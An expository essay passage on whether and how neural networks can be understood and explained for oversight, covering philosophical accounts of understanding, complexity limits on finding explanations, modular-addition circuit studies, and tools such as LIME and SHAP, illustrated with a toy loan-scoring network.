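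Some evidence points the other way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly becomes good at new ones. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with a more compact method. The best-known cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, where a compact method exists. A language model has to handle balloons as well as arithmetic, so a short account might cover some of its abilities completely and others hardly at all.

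Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described the way physics describes a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure without mentioning single atoms. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network aren't interchangeable either.

They therefore propose that people understand a network through the process that produced it. Its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and its learning rule fit into a few pages of code, and researchers who know them can build variations and adapt them to new tasks. The weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs.

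Knowing a model's objective can help an overseer who also knows something about the training data. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew that the model's objective was to match past outcomes, and who knew how hospitals treat asthma, could suspect this problem without seeing the model's weights.

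But knowing how a network came about only helps people decide what kinds of fault to look for, and they still have to find out which ones it has. Two banks could train the loan network in the same way on different customers, and only one of the resulting networks might give lower risk scores to richer customers who take on debt. Lillicrap and Kording are also unsure how long the problem will last. They think that people may one day understand a trained network, that people may prove they can't, or that a superhuman AI might understand one even if people can't.

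### Predicting every behaviour

Anyone with a copy of a model can predict perfectly what it will do with a given input by running it, without understanding how the model works. Predicting its behaviour on every input is much harder. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Nobody can try them all, so anyone who claims that the model will never do something needs a reason that applies to all prompts.

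Creel argues that such a reason requires a model of the system's parts and how they process inputs, and that the only way to predict the result of some programs is to complete the computation. Mathematicians have proved some limits of this kind. Even a system that is very well understood can be hard to predict. An engineer who knows everything about the 6502 processor still can't tell what an unfamiliar game will put on the screen without running it or working through its code.

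Prediction without understanding is also common. Creel gives the example of a political model in which a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, but critics don't regard it as a satisfying theory until someone explains the process behind it. Hubert and Malfatti argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023) that making novel predictions isn't a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding.

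This suggests that an overseer shouldn't have to predict everything a system does. The bank employee needs to predict the kinds of cases the scorer will get wrong, but not its exact score for each customer.

### Three kinds of partial transparency

As an alternative to full transparency, Creel asks which part of a system someone needs to know about. "Functional" transparency means knowing which algorithm the system carries out. "Structural" transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and "run" transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others.

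Engineers can trace every unit of a small neural network, and in that sense they know how its code works. However, they lack functional transparency for all but the smallest networks, meaning they don't know what method the network has learned for sorting its inputs. Knowing more about the method wouldn't reveal every fault. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, and an astronomer could study the software for years without discovering the corruption.

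The extra zero in the applicant's debt is a fault of this last kind, while explaining the odd scores of richer customers takes functional or structural knowledge. Full transparency would need all three kinds, but Creel thinks one can be enough for a particular goal.

### Knowing facts and being able to use them

Someone can know every relevant fact about a system and still not understand it, because they don't see how the facts connect. Hubert and Malfatti take an example from the philosopher Christoph Kelp, in which a person knows that gravity explains how a cannonball falls, and that the conservation of energy also explains it, but doesn't realise that the second explanation follows from the first. For Kelp, maximal understanding therefore requires knowledge that is "fully comprehensive" and as well connected as possible. "Fully comprehensive" here means covering everything there is to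 know, which is a much stricter standard than covering what matters for a task.

The same gap could exist at the bank. Suppose an employee has read in the manual that some richer customers' risk scores fall as their debt rises. A colleague then mistakenly enters €10,000 of debt for a customer who earns €50,000 and owes nothing. The employee might remember the warning but still assume that the error makes the customer look riskier. Someone able to use the warning would realise that the customer now looks safer, and that checking only high scores would miss the error.

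Some philosophers make this ability central to understanding. Henk de Regt's theory, as described in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, is about scientists and their theories. One sufficient test of whether a theory is intelligible to scientists is whether they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. To understand a phenomenon, they need an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence, and is internally consistent.

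On this view, intelligibility depends on a person's skills as well as on the theory. De Regt and Dieks (2003) add in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that intelligibility can change over time. A description of a network that means nothing to a bank employee could be intelligible to an engineer, and one that engineers cannot understand today could become intelligible once they have better concepts.

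The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that leaving things out can improve understanding. Her example in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) is water dripping from a tap. An exact model would have to include the drop's constantly changing shape, gravity, and the size and material of the nozzle. A simplified model ignores gravity and treats the water near the breaking point as a vertical line. Both assumptions are false, but they help show why different liquids form drops of the same shape. Elgin thinks someone with every detail might never notice this pattern, because too much information would hide it. In *Models in Scientific Understanding* (2018), she even claims that an omniscient God would do well to use such models.

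If Elgin is right, a complete account isn't always the best one, even for someone who could grasp all of it. Hubert and Malfatti also treat understanding as a matter of degree, and their conditions for ideal understanding require only "sufficient" truth and accuracy.

### Does this make understanding too cheap?

These standards may let almost anyone claim to understand a model. The reviewer of de Regt's book points out that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, can be easy to use, consistent, and compatible with the evidence. Hubert and Malfatti note that a person can become an expert in astrology while thinking it is fantasy. An overseer with a neat but invented story about why a scorer refuses people may feel that they understand the scorer. *From Explanation to Understanding* (de Regt, 2019) cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that such feelings are often misleading.

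De Regt answers that his theory still contains norms. He excludes intelligent design, for example, because its principles can't produce specific explanations that fit the evidence. The reviewer replies that de Regt accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles are also loose, so it isn't clear that he draws the line consistently. Elgin's conditions are stricter. Understanding must be grounded in fact, respond to evidence, and let a person draw nontrivial inferences. Someone who keeps adjusting a just-so story to fit new cases isn't letting the evidence count against it, even if the story has fit every case so far.

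Other philosophers want understanding to be tied more closely to truth. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that these philosophers have several plausible replies to Elgin. One natural reply is that a physicist who ignores gravity in a drop of water correctly believes that gravity makes no difference there, and doesn't believe that it is absent.

The two sides end up largely agreeing that, for oversight, people need to know where a simplification stops working. "More debt means more risk" is a good simplification of the loan network for applicants like the one it refused, but it is false for some richer customers. An employee who knows only the simplification will do as well as one who also knows this exception, until the bank starts using the score to set interest rates.

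## Are there provable limits on explaining a network?

Working out one GPT-2 token by hand would take 95 years, but a better method might make that unnecessary. A mathematical proof can rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved several limits on explaining networks. Each limit applies to a precisely defined kind of explanation, so its relevance to oversight depends on whether an overseer needs that kind.

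### The smallest sufficient reason

Suppose the bank tries a scorer that asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant's income is low ($A$), whether their debt is high ($B$), and whether they have ever missed a payment ($C$). It refuses the loan if

$$C \text{ or } (A \text{ and } B).$$

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has a low income and high debt but has never missed a payment. A sufficient reason for this decision is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees a refusal whatever the other answers are. "Low income and high debt" is sufficient, because the bank would still refuse if the applicant had missed a payment. "Low income" alone isn't, because someone with a low income, low debt and no missed payments gets the loan.

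Another applicant answers yes to all three questions. "Low income and high debt" is again a sufficient reason, and neither part is sufficient alone. But "missed a payment" is a smaller sufficient reason. Someone who starts with all three answers and removes unnecessary ones can therefore end up with a reason that isn't the smallest.

With 40 questions instead of three, there are about 1.1 trillion sets of answers to consider, and testing a single set can mean running the scorer on billions of combinations of the remaining answers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied whether shortcuts exist for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. A perceptron adds up a weight for each "yes" and compares the total with a threshold, like the bank's hand-written points system. A decision diagram asks one question at a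 time and branches on the answer, and decision trees are a special case. A multilayer network has hidden units, like the loan network. The results depend on the question as well as on the model:

| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few answers must change to reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
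| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these answers get a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. For a perceptron, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. The bank ranks the applicant's answers by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision it made, then keeps answers from the top of the list until changing the remaining ones could not reverse that decision.

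The other labels refer to classes of harder problems. For a problem in NP, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as with a completed sudoku, but finding one may take very long. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. For a problem in coNP, proof of a "no" answer can be checked quickly. For example, a single accepted applicant with a low income proves that low income isn't a sufficient reason for refusal. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ combine the two difficulties, because they require finding a set of answers that works for *every* combination of the others. Such problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is probably harder still.

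Checking sufficient reasons is hard for networks because networks can compute logical formulas. If the inputs are 0 or 1, a hidden unit that computes $1 - x$ acts as "not", and one that computes $x + y - 1$ and replaces negative results with zero acts as "and". Units like these can be combined into a network for any logical formula. The network outputs "no" for every input exactly when the formula can never be true, and deciding whether a formula can never be true is coNP-complete. A fast way to check sufficient reasons in all networks would solve that problem.

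These results support the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further assumption and with limits on the size of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. But the results compare whole classes of models, so they give little help to a bank choosing between a huge decision tree and the nine-parameter loan network. Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy tree still stands. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the definitive notion of interpretability.

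### Finding the responsible circuit

A sufficient reason concerns a model's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about a model's internal components in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed.

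In the loan network, the first hidden unit is a sufficient circuit for refusing the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. If an engineer sets the second hidden unit to zero, $z$ becomes $1.5 \times 1.7 - 0.6 = 1.95$, and the bank still refuses. But the same circuit gives the wrong answer for a similar applicant, who has the same income and €13,000 of debt. The whole network gives $z = -0.11$ and accepts, while the first unit alone gives 0.69 and refuses.

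Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it has to match the network on known inputs and global if it has to match on all possible inputs. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete in the local case and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the global case. They think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem faithful in tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't remove the difficulty either, because they prove that several standard kinds of approximation are also intractable.

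An easier goal is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. One simple way to find such a circuit is to switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a fast method exists for a single input. They think a popular automated method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Other work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), pursues automated circuit discovery with guarantees.

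An engineer could learn something from a quasi-minimal circuit, since it identifies a neuron that matters for the output. But it would be a poor basis for telling an overseer that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

### Hard in the worst case

If the usual assumptions hold, these hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles chosen for their difficulty, whereas a loan scorer learns from repayment records and may have structure that makes it much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues mention their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

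Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, mainly because existing methods give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, since a bad method can fail on an easy problem, but it is enough that optimists should explain what the helpful structure is. Adolfi and colleagues also say that intractability shouldn't stop efforts to interpret networks, and they suggest borrowing tools from logic. Programs for solving logical formulas often do well on NP-complete problems in practice, and the local circuit problems can be translated into such formulas.

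A provider can also choose a design that makes some questions easy to answer. In a neural additive model, the subject of *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), a separate small network processes each input, and the model adds up the results. If every input is a yes-or-no answer, each small network can only produce two values, so the model is equivalent to a perceptron and the bank can find the smallest sufficient reason quickly. However, because the model processes each input separately, it can't learn that debt is only a problem when income is low.

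### An explanation shorter than the model

The results so far concern how long it takes to find an explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks whether a good short explanation exists at all. He treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates the model $f$, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

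The central proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that $g$ gives the same output as $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$ then also computes $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ can't be any longer:

$$g(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \;\Rightarrow\; K(f) \le K(g).$$

It follows that if an explanation $g$ is simpler than the model $f$ by this measure, so that $K(g) < K(f)$, then $g$ must be wrong for at least one input.

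The proof is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest". It also implies less about large networks than it seems to, because $K$ doesn't measure the number of parameters. If an engineer added a million hidden units to the loan network and gave their outputs a weight of zero, the nine-parameter version would still explain the network perfectly. Similarly, a large network that has learned to add numbers may have a very short exact explanation.

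The theorem also applies only to explanations that imitate the model. In all four cases of the loan network, a higher income either lowers the risk score or leaves it unchanged. The statement "a higher income never raises the risk score" is therefore short and true for every applicant, although nobody could use it to calculate a score. Such statements are still very useful to an overseer. For example, if a customer's score rises after a pay rise and nothing else has changed, something other than the network's calculation has gone wrong.

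Rao has two further arguments that explanations of complex models must be long or inaccurate. One concerns functions whose yes-or-no outputs are random. He claims that even an explanation nearly as long as the full list of outputs would almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and give "no" for the rest, which would make it wrong on about 20% of inputs. His proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the full list's length. Random functions are also a poor model of useful networks, since nobody can use examples of a random function's outputs to predict its outputs on new inputs.

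The other argument is that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If an explanation divides each input into ten ranges and lists an output for every combination, two inputs need 100 entries and 20 inputs need $10^{20}$. But there are other ways to explain a function, and a points system with 20 questions needs only 20 weights and a threshold. Rao also shows that the exponent can be much lower than the number of inputs when real data are concentrated in a small part of the possible range, and that explanations of a model's behaviour near one input can be much simpler than global ones.

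### Does this make some regulation impossible?

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. He argues that human understanding has some limit, that unrestricted models can exceed it by any amount, and that the error grows as the gap widens.

The last step doesn't follow from the theorems Rao uses to support it. Those theorems show only that a simpler explanation must be wrong on at least one input, and the minimum error they give doesn't grow with the model's complexity. Another of his theorems gives an error that does grow, but in its proof a key quantity first shrinks as the model gets more complex and is later assumed to grow. Suppose a scorer follows a simple rule, with random exceptions for one in a million possible applicants. As the number of possible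 applicants grows, the list of exceptions gets longer and the scorer's complexity rises without limit, but the simple rule remains right for 99.9999% of them.

The conclusion does hold if "negligible" means no error on any input. It then supports Spain's objection to the word "fully", if fully understanding a system means having an exact account of everything it does. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it calls for complex systems to be accurate and their outputs to be interpretable. But Article 13 doesn't require a simple program that reproduces every output. A manual can truthfully describe a scorer's accuracy and known failures without reproducing its outputs.

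His practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. He recommends that rules for explanations specify how much error is acceptable, become stricter as the risk rises, and vary with the explanation's purpose. A bank's auditor and a rejected applicant could then receive different explanations, each accurate enough for its use.

### Undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it, even with unlimited time. The classic example is determining whether a given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

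One run of a typical network takes a fixed number of steps and always stops, unlike some of the programs Turing considered, so his result doesn't rule out predicting what an AI system will do. There are also only finitely many prompts of a given length, so someone with unlimited time could answer any question about the network's responses to them by trying them all. In practice, there are too many prompts to try in the time available.

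An AI agent that can run code and store notes without limit is closer to the machines Turing studied. Even then, his theorem only rules out a single method for deciding whether each possible program will stop, and programmers often prove that a particular program will. An overseer worried that an agent will run forever can also set a time limit.

Rao's theorem is hard to use in practice because, as he notes, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general. A provider can show that a model is simple by writing a short program that matches it, but there is no general method for showing that no such program exists. A provider that cited the theorem to excuse a bad explanation would therefore struggle to show that a better one was impossible.

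### Using partial understanding in a proof

Proofs can also help show what a network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers then tried to prove, without running each model on every sequence, that its accuracy was at least a certain level.

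They first worked out how the models do the task. Attention gives more weight to larger numbers, so that each number gets roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The model then copies the number that receives the most attention. The more of this account a proof used, the less calculation it needed, but the weaker its guarantee became:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
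|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use simplified versions of the model's parts | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these small transformers is right on certain simpler sequences made from a sequence's numbers, it must also be right on that sequence. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

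The third proof replaces parts of the model with simpler versions that match the researchers' explanation. Its guarantee is much weaker because it has to assume the worst about whatever is left over. Proofs of this kind gave stronger guarantees for models that the explanation fitted more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the strength of the guarantee to grade an explanation. This would help an auditor tell a faithful account of a network from a merely plausible one.

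The approach failed when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each error was small, but they couldn't explain why the errors didn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that they did. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, proofs of this kind may not scale to large models, even when the models work well. The experiment can't show whether they are right, because it used models with a single layer and no ordinary hidden units.

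Even a proven guarantee of 95.3% accuracy wouldn't show an overseer which sequences a model gets wrong. It allows for errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, although the models fail on only about 13,000 on average. It also assumes that every sequence is equally likely, whereas a bank would need a guarantee for the customers it actually has.

### Several explanations of one network

Suppose a small network flags loan applications that only one of two co-borrowers has signed. Its first hidden unit adds up the signatures. Its second is 1 if both people have signed and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second value from the first, and flags the application if the result is 1:

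| Signatures | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One engineer explains that the network counts the signatures and subtracts two if both people have signed. Another explains that it computes whether anyone has signed ($h_1 - h_2$) and whether both have ($h_2$), then flags the application if the first is true and the second is false. Only the first account includes a count, but both correctly predict the result for every application and what happens if someone changes the activations by hand.

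Researchers often use a test of this last kind, called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then alter the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, which are weighted sums of activations. This restriction doesn't guarantee a single explanation, because both engineers' maps are linear.

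The problem gets much worse without the restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, arbitrarily powerful maps can connect any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, if the input can still be identified from the network's activations, a powerful enough map can look up the value the algorithm would have had for that input. The map then does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can't learn anything about a network from causal abstraction unless they also assume something about how networks store information.

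This is a serious problem for the test, but it doesn't make all explanations equally good. The two engineers' maps are each a simple sum, and most people would reject a map as complicated as the network itself. But it is hard to say how complicated a map can be, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade its simplicity against its accuracy. More optimistic researchers don't have a proof either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but they say the field's success depends on a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

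An overseer who wants to know when the signature checker will flag an application can use either engineer's account. A law requiring the provider to state what the network "really" computes before deciding would be harder to satisfy, because neither engineer is wrong.

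## Does explaining the whole model explain each intermediate step?

The two engineers who explained the signature checker agreed about which applications it flags but described different steps. Researchers have similarly disagreed since 2023 about how networks that learned to add compute their answers, though they knew from the start what the networks were supposed to compute and could confirm that the networks computed it.

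### Adding angles on a clock

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly. "It adds modulo 113" is therefore an almost perfect global explanation, and far shorter than a full description of the network.

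Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles, a method now known as the clock procedure. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, and 10 + 3 works like this:

1. Place both numbers on a circle. The number 10 is at 300°, where the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1.
2. Combine these four values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
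3. Score every possible answer $c$ with the formula 0.87 × cos(30° × $c$) + 0.5 × sin(30° × $c$). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

The number 13 appears nowhere in this calculation.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five patterns, but improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

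### Averaging positions instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. The clock procedure has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. In networks whose attention could not vary with the input, they found a different method, which they named the pizza procedure.

A pizza network averages the two positions. The midpoint between 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock is at (0.25, 0.07), an angle of 15° as seen from the centre. The network doubles this angle to 30°, the position of 1 o'clock.

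This works less well when the numbers are far apart. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no angle at all. The same is true of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. On a single circle, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum modulo 12 | Angle between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
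| 10 + 11 = 9 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues report perfect accuracy for both procedures.

### What "it adds modulo 59" leaves out

An overseer who knows only that a network adds modulo 59 can predict all its outputs and check any of them. But they don't know which sums it gets right by a small margin, or what would happen if someone altered it. When Zhong and colleagues cut a clock network down to three circles, it still got every sum right, but a pizza network cut down in the same way got only 91.4% right. An engineer who compressed both networks to save memory could therefore make one unreliable, and the global explanation would give the overseer no reason to expect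 it.

Knowing both procedures wouldn't be enough either. Zhong and colleagues found that, by a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in circles. They left detailed analysis of the others for future work.

Steps can also change before behaviour does. In an example of grokking, the accuracy of the network that adds modulo 113 jumped on new pairs after thousands of rounds of training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it did using only the five circles, and this measure improved gradually before the jump. Someone watching the accuracy would have seen no progress. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. That makes them more useful for studying a change afterwards than for warning an overseer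 about one.

### A disagreement about the steps

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the network's hidden units, but not how the units compute the outputs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the hidden units of a pizza network double the angle, but they did so by running every input through the network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the doubling works.

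Each hidden unit is most active when the midpoint lies in one particular direction. It then raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others. Suppose there were infinitely many units, with their directions $\varphi$ spread evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, their effects on the score of answer $c$ would add up to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0, \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

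where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The right-hand side is two thirds of the clock score. A real network has a limited number of units, 512 in this case, and each supplies one rectangle towards the area under the curve.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the exact area by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, though, they could only prove upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error, depending on the circle, partly because they had no efficient way to account for errors that cancel out. They also found that the clock formula fitted this pizza network's scores better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%. Most hidden units also responded weakly to a second circle with twice the spacing, on which opposite numbers coincide, and this response strengthened the scores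 exactly where the midpoints were weak.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why some designs learn a handful of circles and others learn every possible one.

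In the follow-up *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the hidden units were nearly identical in the two networks, and in both they formed the disc of midpoints expected of a pizza. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This conclusion may be too strong, because Zhong and colleagues had found a difference between the two networks. They measured how little the right answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means no dependence, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The networks still differ in this way even though they share a first stage, so the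 two procedures may be variants of one method rather than identical.

The description "It adds modulo 59" was true of these networks, but it could not have settled the disagreement because it fits every proposed procedure.

### From the parts back to the whole

Knowing the steps doesn't guarantee understanding the whole either, as the fully recorded 6502 chip showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that a complete record of a network's calculations is seldom illuminating, even though it proves that the network gives a certain output.

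Better descriptions of single units don't necessarily show what the network does. In a pizza network, one hidden unit might be accurately described as active when the midpoint lies in the upper half of the circle. A reader could have 512 such descriptions, all correct, and still not guess that the network adds. No single unit contains the doubled angle, which exists only in the sum of the units' effects. Researchers who knew what the units respond to still had more to explain, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) sets out to describe quantitatively how the units' separate patterns combine into the network's overall method.

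These units are also unusually tidy, because most respond mainly to one circle. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't always make a single unit respond this way, even on this task.

Testing parts one at a time can also mislead, because parts interact. The three-question loan scorer refuses anyone who has missed a payment, or who has both a low income and high debt. An applicant with all three problems would still be refused if any one answer changed. Someone who tested the answers one at a time would correctly find that no single change makes a difference, but might wrongly conclude that none of the answers matters. An engineer who switches off hidden units one at a time can make the same mistake when one unit backs up another.

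### Surrogate models, LIME and SHAP

Most explanation tools that a bank could buy don't examine hidden units at all. They fit something simpler to the model's inputs and outputs.

A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained to copy the original. Its training data are the original's outputs on many inputs, instead of real repayments. Its fidelity is how closely the two models agree, for example the percentage of applicants who get the same verdict from both, so it can have perfect fidelity even if the original predicts repayment poorly.

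Even perfect fidelity can hide something important. Suppose the bank replaces the nine-parameter loan network with the local formula from the refused applicant's case, and refuses anyone for whom

$$1.53 \times \text{debt} - 1.23 \times \text{income} + 1.59 > 0.$$

For everyone who earns at least €23,000, this rule gives the same verdict as the network, so its fidelity is 100%. But when the formula is turned into a risk score, it gives 0.01 for a customer who earns €50,000 and owes nothing, and 0.05 if the same customer owes €10,000. The network's scores are 0.09 and 0.07, so the surrogate is wrong about whether debt raises or lowers this customer's score.

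LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. It makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, counting the closest copies most. Fidelity now means that the simple model agrees with the original near this applicant. If the bank applied LIME to $z$, the network's output before the final formula, and kept the changes to the refused applicant's data small enough, it would recover the weights 1.53 for debt and −1.23 for income.

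The weight of 1.53 combines two routes through the network. Debt adds 1.80 through the first hidden unit and takes away 0.27 through the second:

$$1.5 \times 1.2 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 1.80 - 0.27 = 1.53.$$

The route that lowers the score causes the oddity among richer customers, and LIME's exact answer for this applicant contains no trace of it.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, divides an output among the inputs using a formula from game theory. It starts from a baseline applicant, substitutes the real applicant's answers one at a time, and averages the effect of each answer over all possible orders. If the real applicant has all three problems and the baseline applicant has none, the missed payment triggers the refusal in four of the six orders, and low income and high debt trigger it in one each. Their SHAP values are therefore 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which add up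 to the whole change from acceptance to refusal. Real models have far too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The values also depend on the baseline.

None of these methods can identify the steps, because different steps can produce the same outputs. One scorer might first check whether the applicant has both a low income and high debt, then refuse if they do or if they have missed a payment. Another might check whether the applicant has a low income or a missed payment, then whether they have high debt or a missed payment, and refuse if both are true. The two scorers make the same decision for all eight possible applicants, so a surrogate, LIME or SHAP would give the same explanation for both, with the same fidelity.

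### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information. Zednik uses them to sort out explanations of AI:

| Level | Question | Adding network | Loan network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why does that suit its surroundings? | The sum modulo 113 | A risk score that should track repayment |
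| Algorithmic | How does it compute this? | It places numbers on circles and combines them | It computes two weighted sums, sets negative ones to zero, and combines them |
| Implementational | Where does this happen? | In particular attention heads and hidden units | In two hidden units, running on a particular computer |

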